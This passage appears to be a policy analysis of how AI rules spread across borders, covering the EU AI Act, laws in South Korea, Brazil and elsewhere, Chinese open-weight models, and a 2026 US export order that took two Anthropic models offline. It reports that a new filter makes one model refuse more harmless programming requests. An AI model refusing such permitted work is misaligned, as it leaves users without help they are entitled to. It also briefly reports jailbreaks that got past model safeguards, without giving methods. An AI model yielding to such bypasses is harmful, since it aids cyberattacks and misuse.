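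The Commission's draft at that time had no special rules for what Siegmann and Anderljung called foundation models, the broad models on which other companies build products. They nonetheless thought these models might spread European standards. A developer would want its customers to be able to build products legal in Europe, so it might design the model to meet European requirements from the start. They also foresaw that the EU might add specific rules for these models, which it did.

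Most of the forecast about companies remains untested because it focused on the rules for high-risk systems, which will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies may have prepared for the original date, but they can still change their plans. Only the part about foundation models can be examined now, and that part of the forecast was more tentative.

### Whether developers changed what they do worldwide

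The large developers mostly offer the same models in Europe as elsewhere, and their safety policies apply wherever people use the models. Company spillover would produce this pattern, but so would companies adopting the policies for other reasons, and the adoption dates suggest that many did.

Anthropic published its first framework for dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all more than a year before the Act's duties applied. Also in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The Code then drew on these frameworks. Much of the influence therefore ran from company practice to European law.

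The EU could still have influenced the early frameworks, because Parliament was already demanding rules for foundation models in mid-2023 and companies may have wanted to show that they could regulate themselves. But the British and American governments were pressing for voluntary commitments at the same time. Meta's conduct is evidence against a large European role, because it published its framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul, but refused to sign the Code five months later.

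The timing at xAI fits European influence better, though one company's timing is only suggestive. The company published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for the final version. It released that version in August, the month the duties took effect and a few weeks after it agreed to sign the safety chapter.

The Act's greater effect may be to make it harder for companies to abandon earlier promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A company that relaxes its safeguards for this reason now has to explain to the AI Office how it still meets its legal duties. If it offers the same model worldwide, users outside Europe would benefit too. This protection is limited because the Code lets companies revise their frameworks, and the AI Office has yet to stop any company from weakening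 its framework.

No study appears to have compared developers' testing, security or safeguards before and after August 2025 and separated the Act's effect from other causes. Such a study would be difficult because the European duties were the only binding ones of this kind for just five months, until California began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks in January 2026. Researchers would also need the reports that developers send to the AI Office, which are largely confidential. The evidence so far is much stronger that the Act made existing practice compulsory than that it created new practice worldwide.

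### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

The evidence is better on whether European rules make developers stay away. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States and uses public sources to find the most likely reason for each delay.

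In the dataset, 11% of the 375 releases came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The total of 68 cases of delay or non-release seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.

The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially for training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video had more trouble than text-only models. The EU and Britain have nearly the same data protection law, so the law's wording alone can't explain the higher EU rate. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance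 on how the law applies to language models.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from using the leading model. By one index of capability, the UK never had to wait for it, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was not available there as a web application. European software developers could still use the model through its programming interface from the first day.

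GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during the last ten months of the dataset, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Europe. Several released specialised models only to selected users, and an American export order later made Anthropic withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation.

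These findings have important limits. The dataset ends before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so it can't show how developers respond to a serious threat of fines or withdrawal. It leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. Companies rarely publish their full reasons for a delay, and a company that dislikes European law may blame it for a product that was not ready. A simple count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model.

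The method would also miss the clearest form of company spillover. If a developer held back a model everywhere until it met European requirements, or trained it differently worldwide to meet them, the European and American release dates would be the same and the dataset would show no delay. The figures therefore measure only how often companies treated Europe separately and can't be used to count how often European rules changed a model.

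The delayed European launches of some language models show how companies responded when data protection rules affected training data. A second training run is expensive, so the simple model predicts that a developer will either comply everywhere or leave Europe. Some developers instead launched elsewhere, waited for regulators to clarify the rules, and then launched in Europe. They lost only a few weeks or months of European sales. Developers could respond to a safety rule in the same way, particularly if it is vague. Markeviciute points out in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the effect of the AI Act itself may only appear in the coming years.

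### What the European market is worth to developers

A developer's willingness to comply depends partly on how much it earns in Europe, but the data on AI revenue there are poor. Google's parent company earned about 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and Meta earns a little over a fifth of its revenue in Europe, but in both cases the revenue comes largely from advertising. There seems to be no comparable public figure for OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. Based on that estimate and the Google and Meta figures, a rough guess is that a leading American developer earns 15 to 25% of its revenue in Europe.

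Suppose a company that sells only AI earns $10 billion a year worldwide. Its European revenue would be between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion, and the largest possible fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be $300 million, or about six to ten weeks of European sales. The company would lose more by leaving Europe for a year, or by being ordered to withdraw its models for several months, than by paying the maximum fine. This comparison overstates the value of staying, because running the models for European customers costs money, but a company that expects the market to grow will also count future sales.

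A company with large businesses outside AI, however, might prefer to withhold a risky AI product from Europe, because the Act bases fines on all of a company's revenue, which Nagrath objects to. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $8.5 billion. In January 2025 it put its annual AI revenue at $13 billion, a figure that has probably grown a lot since. If a quarter of that $13 billion came from Europe, the maximum fine would exceed two and a half years of European AI sales.

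Nagrath's concern is reasonable in principle, but she exaggerates the likely penalty. The 7% ceiling she cites applies to banned uses of AI, not to breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has also fined American companies far below the legal maximum under its other digital laws, as it did with Google in July.

American developers also have little reason to leave the EU market individually. According to figures Nagrath cites, US-made chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, so a company that left would lose its European customers mostly to American competitors. If several left together, each would lose less to the others, and Europeans would have few alternatives. The EU's leverage therefore depends on American developers continuing to compete for European customers. A joint withdrawal would be more plausible if Washington ordered or encouraged it.

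The EU has far less leverage over Chinese developers. Nagrath puts their share of European chatbot traffic at 0.03%, and among German companies that use AI, only 2% rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen. Traffic figures exclude people who download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, but those users usually pay the developer nothing. A Chinese developer with hardly any European revenue would lose little by ignoring the AI Office, and European users could keep running the models they had already downloaded.

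## Whose AI rules and models other countries adopt

Siegmann and Anderljung also forecast in 2022 that governments outside the EU would copy parts of the AI Act. Those governments have less to gain from copying it than they had from copying the GDPR. A country with a law like the GDPR can hope for an adequacy decision, which saves its companies money. The AI Act offers almost nothing similar, because a Korean or Brazilian developer has to comply with the Act in Europe whatever the law at home requires.

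### AI laws and bills in five countries

South Korea, Japan and Vietnam have AI laws in force. Brazil has a bill halfway through Congress, and Canada's bill has lapsed. Of the five, only South Korea appears to have binding duties in force for developers of the most capable models.

| Country and law | Risk tiers | Duties for the most capable models | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
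| South Korea, AI Basic Act | "High-impact" AI in listed areas; no banned uses | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with most enforcement suspended for at least a year |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | None | None | None | In force since 2025 |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | High, medium and low, plus banned acts | Apparently no separate category | Left largely to government decrees | In force since March 2026, with extra time for existing systems |
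| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | "Excessive" (banned) and high | Test, document and reduce risks of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of turnover in Brazil | Passed the Senate in December 2024; no date for a vote in the Chamber of Deputies as of August 2026 |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | "High-impact" systems | The government proposed some for general-purpose systems | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the gravest offences | Lapsed in January 2025 |

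### What South Korea took from Europe

South Korea's parliament combined 19 earlier proposals into the AI Basic Act in December 2024. When the law took effect on 22 January 2026, officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The claim is true only among national governments, since the EU's duties had applied for more than five months and California's for three weeks.

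The Korean duties start at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a developer may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and may have to report the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble the EU's, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 as a reporting threshold, and California's law also uses that number.

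Lawyers and trade analysts disagree about whether South Korea's AI law copies foreign ones. The American lawyer Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, says it follows the EU's and Colorado's laws. Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea's New AI Law*, published by a free-trade think tank in Brussels, call the similarities superficial. They point out that South Korea banned no uses of AI and does not make companies get outside approval before selling high-impact systems. They are right about these omissions, which remove much of what makes the European law strict. But they also found no specific duties for general-purpose models, and they wrote before a decree set the computing threshold, which now covers much the same kind of model.

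South Korea also left out the EU law's exemption for research and testing before sale. That exemption may protect OpenAI and Anthropic from EU penalties over their test incidents. The Korean law could reach further in such cases, though regulators would first have to show that it covers a company's internal test.

The penalties are much weaker than the EU's. A Korean regulator can fine a company only for not telling users about AI, not appointing a local representative or disobeying an order. A developer that skips its safety assessment can therefore be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the fault, and the fine is at most about $20,000. The ministry has suspended most investigations, corrective orders and fines for at least a year, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths.

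*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) attributes this grace period partly to the EU's delays, so South Korea seems to have followed Europe in both writing rules and postponing them. Korean companies had also asked for more time. In December 2025, 98% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed said they were not ready to comply.

Amazon's cloud division has praised South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment under its AI Basic Act as a reference for other regulators (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). A company that has to obey such laws has an obvious reason to recommend a lenient one. Kang Ji-won, a Korean lawyer, said in November that it was still unclear who had which duties under the act (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Ten days earlier, the government had decided to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

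Washington has complained about other South Korean digital rules but apparently not about the AI Basic Act. In its March 2026 report on trade barriers, USTR objected that South Korea had reserved government contracts for AI chips and cloud services for Korean companies, and that its security rules kept out American cloud providers. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* mentions no complaint about the act. The act's small fines give American companies little to complain about, and the International Trade Administration tells them that South Korea remains attractive and explains how to comply.

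### Brazil's bill and its American critics

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. It bans uses that pose "excessive" risk and puts stricter duties on high-risk ones, as the electronics industry association Abinee's *Brazilian Senate approves AI framework bill* (2026) describes. It also borrows the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In places it goes further than the EU. Developers would have to pay for copyrighted works used to train commercial systems, which is stricter than the EU's approach, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. People affected by high-risk systems could ask for an explanation and a human review.

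Brazilian senators weakened the country's AI bill before passing it, for instance by removing the algorithms that recommend social media posts from the high-risk list. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* reports that two senators who had joined a trip to Washington submitted dozens of amendments, some identically worded. Brazilian industry groups and data-centre executives also argued for weaker rules.

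American companies then took their objections to Washington. The CCIA included the bill in its complaints about Brazil, according to Global Voices' *A report shows that Trump's move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech's* (2025). In October 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked USTR to deal with the bill, arguing that it would create barriers for American AI exports. The association's letter is good evidence of what the industry wanted, but it is unreliable on foreign law. The association got the Brazilian bill's number wrong and asked for changes to the Canadian bill, which had lapsed nine months earlier.

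It is much less clear whether this lobbying delayed the bill. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech’s Proxy War Against Brazil’s New Platform Accountability Rules* reports that USTR proposed its 25% tariff on Brazilian goods on 1 June, partly over digital practices. But the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the repeated postponements to political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would wait until after the elections. No public evidence shows that Washington made the AI bill a condition for lifting the tariff.

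### Japan, Vietnam and Canada

Japan did not follow the EU. In early 2024 members of its governing party proposed legal duties for developers of the most advanced models, but the law parliament passed in May 2025 mainly asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but not fine them. It passed two months before Japan reached a tariff deal with the United States, and the debate about light regulation began before the tariffs.

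Vietnam's law of December 2025 draws more on EU rules. An early draft had four risk levels, including an unacceptable one, and special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The final law has three levels and a list of banned acts, and seems to have dropped the separate category for powerful models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* notes that the United States announced trade frameworks with Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. But no published commitment connects Vietnam's framework to this change in its AI law.

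Canada's bill failed because of domestic politics. The government introduced it in 2022 and later proposed amendments that would have brought it closer to the EU's approach. It lapsed in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced his resignation and suspended Parliament.

Nor is there public evidence that the EU used trade pressure to promote AI laws in any of the five countries.

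### Copying, learning from each other or spreading mistakes

Before the EU had finished the AI Act, Bradford thought AI could be the next field for the Brussels Effect. She argued that the EU's reputation as a regulator makes its laws a natural template. This explains Vietnam's draft and much of Brazil's bill, but it explains less about Japan, or about South Korea's choice of threshold and penalties.

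ITIF also thinks that EU rules spread, but regards this as coercion. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls it "regulatory imperialism" and argues that poorer countries adopt expensive rules to keep access to European trade. The argument is somewhat convincing for data protection but not very convincing for AI, because copying the AI Act doesn't make it easier for a country's companies to enter the European market.

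Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, proposes that governments learn from each other without a single template. He uses a theory called experimentalist governance, developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. Several jurisdictions face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and each tries its own rules while watching the others and copying what seems to work. Crum gives two main reasons to expect this for AI:

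- The risks are less well understood than those to privacy, and developers can adapt AI applications to different countries more easily than they could split a social network.
- Most of the AI Act sets procedures instead of concrete standards. It leaves the details to standards bodies and codes, and it regulates high-risk uses and general-purpose models in different ways. Other governments therefore have no finished design to copy.

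Crum's argument about adapting products is sound for applications but weaker for frontier models, because training a second version of a model costs far more than adapting an application. The Code of Practice has since supplied some of the missing detail. But his theory fits South Korea well, because its law combines European-style duties with an American numerical threshold and small fines of its own.

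Experimentalist governance fits less well in one respect, because it needs results to compare and there are hardly any yet. South Korea has suspended most enforcement, the EU gained its powers over frontier developers only in August 2026, and Japan has no penalties to enforce. Governments have so far been able to learn which rules provoke opposition, as with South Korea's grace period, but not which ones make models safer.

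Other legal scholars, whose argument Crum summarises, worry that the EU might export the Act's faults along with the Act, a "Brussels side effect". The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Those methods work best when an expert can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They handle discrimination or damage to democracy less well, especially when many small harms add up. A government with wider powers could write a better law, but if it has few technical staff, it may copy the European one anyway. Companies and the public might then assume that a certified system respects people's rights.

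Brazil's bill suggests that countries can copy EU rules critically, since it adds rights for affected people to the EU's risk categories. South Korea gives more support to the warning about uncritical copying. According to Lee, its requirements focus on processes and do little to address whether the resulting systems are safe. The same criticism applies to the EU's rules for frontier models, because a company that follows the Code sets its own risk limits. A country that copied the Code faithfully would have the same weakness in its own rules.

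The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* uses companies' own statements as evidence that the Act is already spreading. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mention the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. But a company that sells in Europe has to comply with the Act there, so mentioning it doesn't show that the company follows it anywhere else. *EU AI법 집행 본격화* (이 and 남, 2026) reported in August that Korean industry expected little extra effect from EU enforcement because South Korea already had its own law.

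### The American export packages

The EU offers other governments a legal text, while the United States and China offer them technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The US government can support these packages with loans and diplomacy.

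The packages must include measures to secure the models and must comply with American export controls. Like the chip rules, these conditions concern who can obtain the technology. The order does not require developers to test exported models for dangerous behaviour or buyers' governments to have a safety law.

The programme might discourage such laws. The Consumer Technology Association told USTR that acting on Brazil's bill would promote the programme's goals. If Washington accepted this argument, it would treat a foreign safety rule as an obstacle to the exports it subsidises. In October 2025, the United States also signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea that promote AI exports and "pro-innovation" policies. Under these agreements, the countries' AI safety institutes are to work together on measuring and testing AI. This could eventually produce shared tests, but the agreements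 don't oblige any developer to use them.

### China's models, rules and proposed organisation

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot let anyone download many of their models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows users to copy, change and sell the model and has no safety conditions. A foreign ministry or start-up can run such a model on its own computers without signing a contract with China. If it already has suitable chips, it does not need permission from the US government either.

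China regulates AI strictly at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep out content the government forbids, and many must pass a security assessment and register their service. But the rules exempt services that are not available to the public in China. A national framework published in 2025 discusses dangers such as weapons and loss of control over AI, but it is voluntary.

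Some Chinese rules still affect foreign users through the models. Chinese developers train models to avoid politically sensitive answers, and that training stays in the weights that foreigners download. R1's training often blocked answers about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, even when the model ran on American computers. Perplexity, an American AI company, retrained R1 to remove the censorship, which was easy for a capable user to do. This company spillover from a Chinese rule happened because keeping a separate foreign version would have taken extra work.

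Security did not spread as well. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a government that promotes American models, and the version of R1 it tested is now old, but the gap was too large to dismiss.

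China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it that November. China presented it as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate rules. The proposal did not set safety standards for members' models, so a country could accept China's technology and join the organisation without taking on a duty to test models.

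### Why open-weight models escape a border rule

The developer of an open-weight model can hardly keep a safer version just for Europe, as the developer of a closed model might, because Europeans could download the less safe version. Any change a regulator obtained would therefore spill over to users everywhere. But the developer earns little or nothing from European downloads, so it has almost no reason to make the change.

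A regulator also can't undo a release, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using and sharing them. They can retrain the model to remove its safeguards without outsiders knowing.

The AI Act covers open-weight models but exempts some of them from certain duties. A developer that publishes the weights and basic information under a free and open licence does not have to prepare technical documents for regulators and business users or appoint a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so on paper a Chinese developer of such a model has the same safety duties as OpenAI.

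The Commission has a partial answer to a developer that avoids the EU market. If a model's licence clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The AI Office can then hold that company responsible. But the company may be a small software firm that knows little about how the original developer trained the model, and the rule doesn't help against someone who runs a private copy to attack a computer network.

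### What governments blocked when they blocked DeepSeek

Governments that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 mostly restricted its app or online service. Italy's data protection authority asked how the company used people's data, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, mainly for security reasons.

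South Korea had more success. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent, and the company withdrew its app from Korean app stores in February 2025. The app returned in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Leverage over market access worked because DeepSeek wanted Korean users for its own service. But anyone in Italy or South Korea could still download DeepSeek's R1 model, and American companies, including Microsoft, were offering it from their own data centres.

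### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are popular with developers. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that these models made up about 17% of downloads on the platform in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model many times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of people.

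Use of DeepSeek's own service varies widely between countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but a much smaller share in North America and most of Europe. These figures suggest that AI services have begun to split into blocs, though partly because American companies do not offer theirs in some of these places. Model downloads are less divided, since many developers in the United States and Europe also build on Chinese models.

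The best open-weight models are now close behind the frontier. If a border rule controls only closed models, a shorter lag gives a government less time before people can download something similar. Benchmarks don't measure every dangerous ability, so the lag for a particular risk could be longer or shorter than they suggest.

### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro as a safety measure. This safeguard suits an open-weight model because it carries over to every downloaded copy, whereas a filter on a company's servers has no effect once users run the model themselves. A determined user could restore some of the missing knowledge through further training, but that takes data, skill and computing power.

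No foreign rule appears to have prompted the decision. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce the danger of cyberattacks, and in August the AI Office sent questions to companies in Asia, Europe and the United States. Moonshot released the model two months later, so European influence is possible, but no public evidence shows that the company received those questions or changed the model because of them. It may also have wanted to reassure business customers or avoid trouble with governments at home and abroad. Moonshot gave users everywhere the same safeguard, although no law outside China seems to have given regulators enough leverage to require it.

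## Rules imposed where developers are based: the 2026 export order and state laws

The EU can influence a frontier developer only while the developer wants European customers. A government with authority over the developer can order it to change a model without offering it a market, and if the company sells that model worldwide, users abroad get the changed version too. In the cost model, a firm can always escape a rule by giving up P, its profit in the regulated market, but to escape its home government it would have to move its offices, staff and data centres to another country. In June 2026 the US government used this authority to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Three American states have also passed laws that require safety plans and incident reports from large developers.

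### From launch to shutdown in four days

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that protect software. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

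On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that his researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy raised the problem during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials.

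Senior officials met on the morning of Friday, 12 June. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at around 1 pm to take both models down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three calls that the weakness was narrow. Officials, who had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency, did not change their minds.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic needed a licence to give access to either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered many foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees, because American export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside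 the country as an export to that person's home country. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. They were offline by about 10 pm.

The dispute then took 18 days to settle:

- **14 to 16 June:** Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington, but the talks ended without an agreement.
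- **17 June:** At the G7 summit in France, Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.
- **18 June:** Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked the Commerce Department for its evidence and its criteria for lifting the order.
- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.
- **26 June:** The department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
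- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available to the public again.

Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so its challenge ended without a ruling on whether the order was legal.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic applied it to Fable 5 everywhere, so a programmer in Brazil now has more legitimate requests refused because of a US government concern.

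The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It will tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a weakness is. Ratings would depend on how much the weakness adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

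These promises resemble duties in the EU's Code of Practice, and Washington obtained them in less than three weeks. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had recently filed to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk of another shutdown could have harmed that plan. Some of the promises also continued Anthropic's nearly two years of cooperation with government testers.

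### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Officials believed the weakness gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials already had doubts about Anthropic, which had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. The government suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China.

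Anthropic replied that less capable models, including some of its competitors', could find the same software flaws. It also said that the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The public evidence favours Anthropic on this weakness, though much of it comes from Anthropic, including the account of CAISI's opinion. The government has not published the evaluation it says it relied on.

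Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to the process, which it said should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order did not explain the danger in detail. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models.

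The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from everywhere. The article also argues that answering a question over the internet does not "release" a model's technology, since the user never sees the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal theory plausible at first sight but doubts that remote use is an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing controls already covered such access. The sceptics have the better argument, but Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the government did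 not need to win in court.

The letter of 30 June allowed the department to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal. Other developers therefore can't tell how secure a model has to be, which makes the order a poor basis for a general norm.

Other companies still had reason to cooperate. On 26 June, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved customers. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to give officials access up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A source quoted by Axios called the result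 a "de-facto licensing regime".

### Why Anthropic could not split its users

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. This is an extreme case of non-divisibility. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that many people reach a model indirectly. A foreign employee of an American company might use one through a sales program without logging in to Anthropic's service.

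With more time, Anthropic could have separated Americans from foreigners by checking identity documents or requiring business customers to vouch for their staff. The partial release of 26 June depended on a list of named institutions. An order that covered only people outside the United States would have been even easier to comply with, because Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept its American customers. This would not have worked for people who disguised their location.

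The worldwide shutdown therefore depended on how the order defined foreigners and on the order taking effect immediately. A safety rule that applied by location and gave developers a year to comply would not create the same difficulty. The new filter is better evidence about ordinary safety rules, because Anthropic could have built a separate version for some countries but chose to use the same one everywhere.

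### Europe's reaction

The European Commission said the American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It began assessing the effects on European users and stressed the need for technological sovereignty (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). The Commission could not restore access itself, because the AI Act doesn't let it make a company offer a model in Europe.

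After the order, the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the right-wing nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders all called for AI sovereignty, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that "a foreign government" had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were using (quoted in Becker, 2026, *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, said Europe depended on American goodwill for the best models. France's official advisory council on AI called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal, in *Dependence Day?* (2026).

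*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. This is probably right, because the dispute concerned one company's safeguards and Americans lost access too. But a hospital that relies on a model has the same problem whatever the reason for the shutdown. The damage was limited this time because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available.

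The order may still have weakened American supply leverage by giving foreign customers a reason to look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, named Mistral and the French cloud company OVHcloud as foundations for a European alternative. A German open-source business group recommended open-weight models because no government can withdraw copies that users already hold. Such models would protect customers from another shutdown but make safety rules harder to enforce. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, warns that freely downloadable models may soon match the hacking abilities of closed ones, without comparable safeguards.

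The policy also looked inconsistent. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the Trump administration, noted that the government was willing to sell advanced chips to China but barred the British from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

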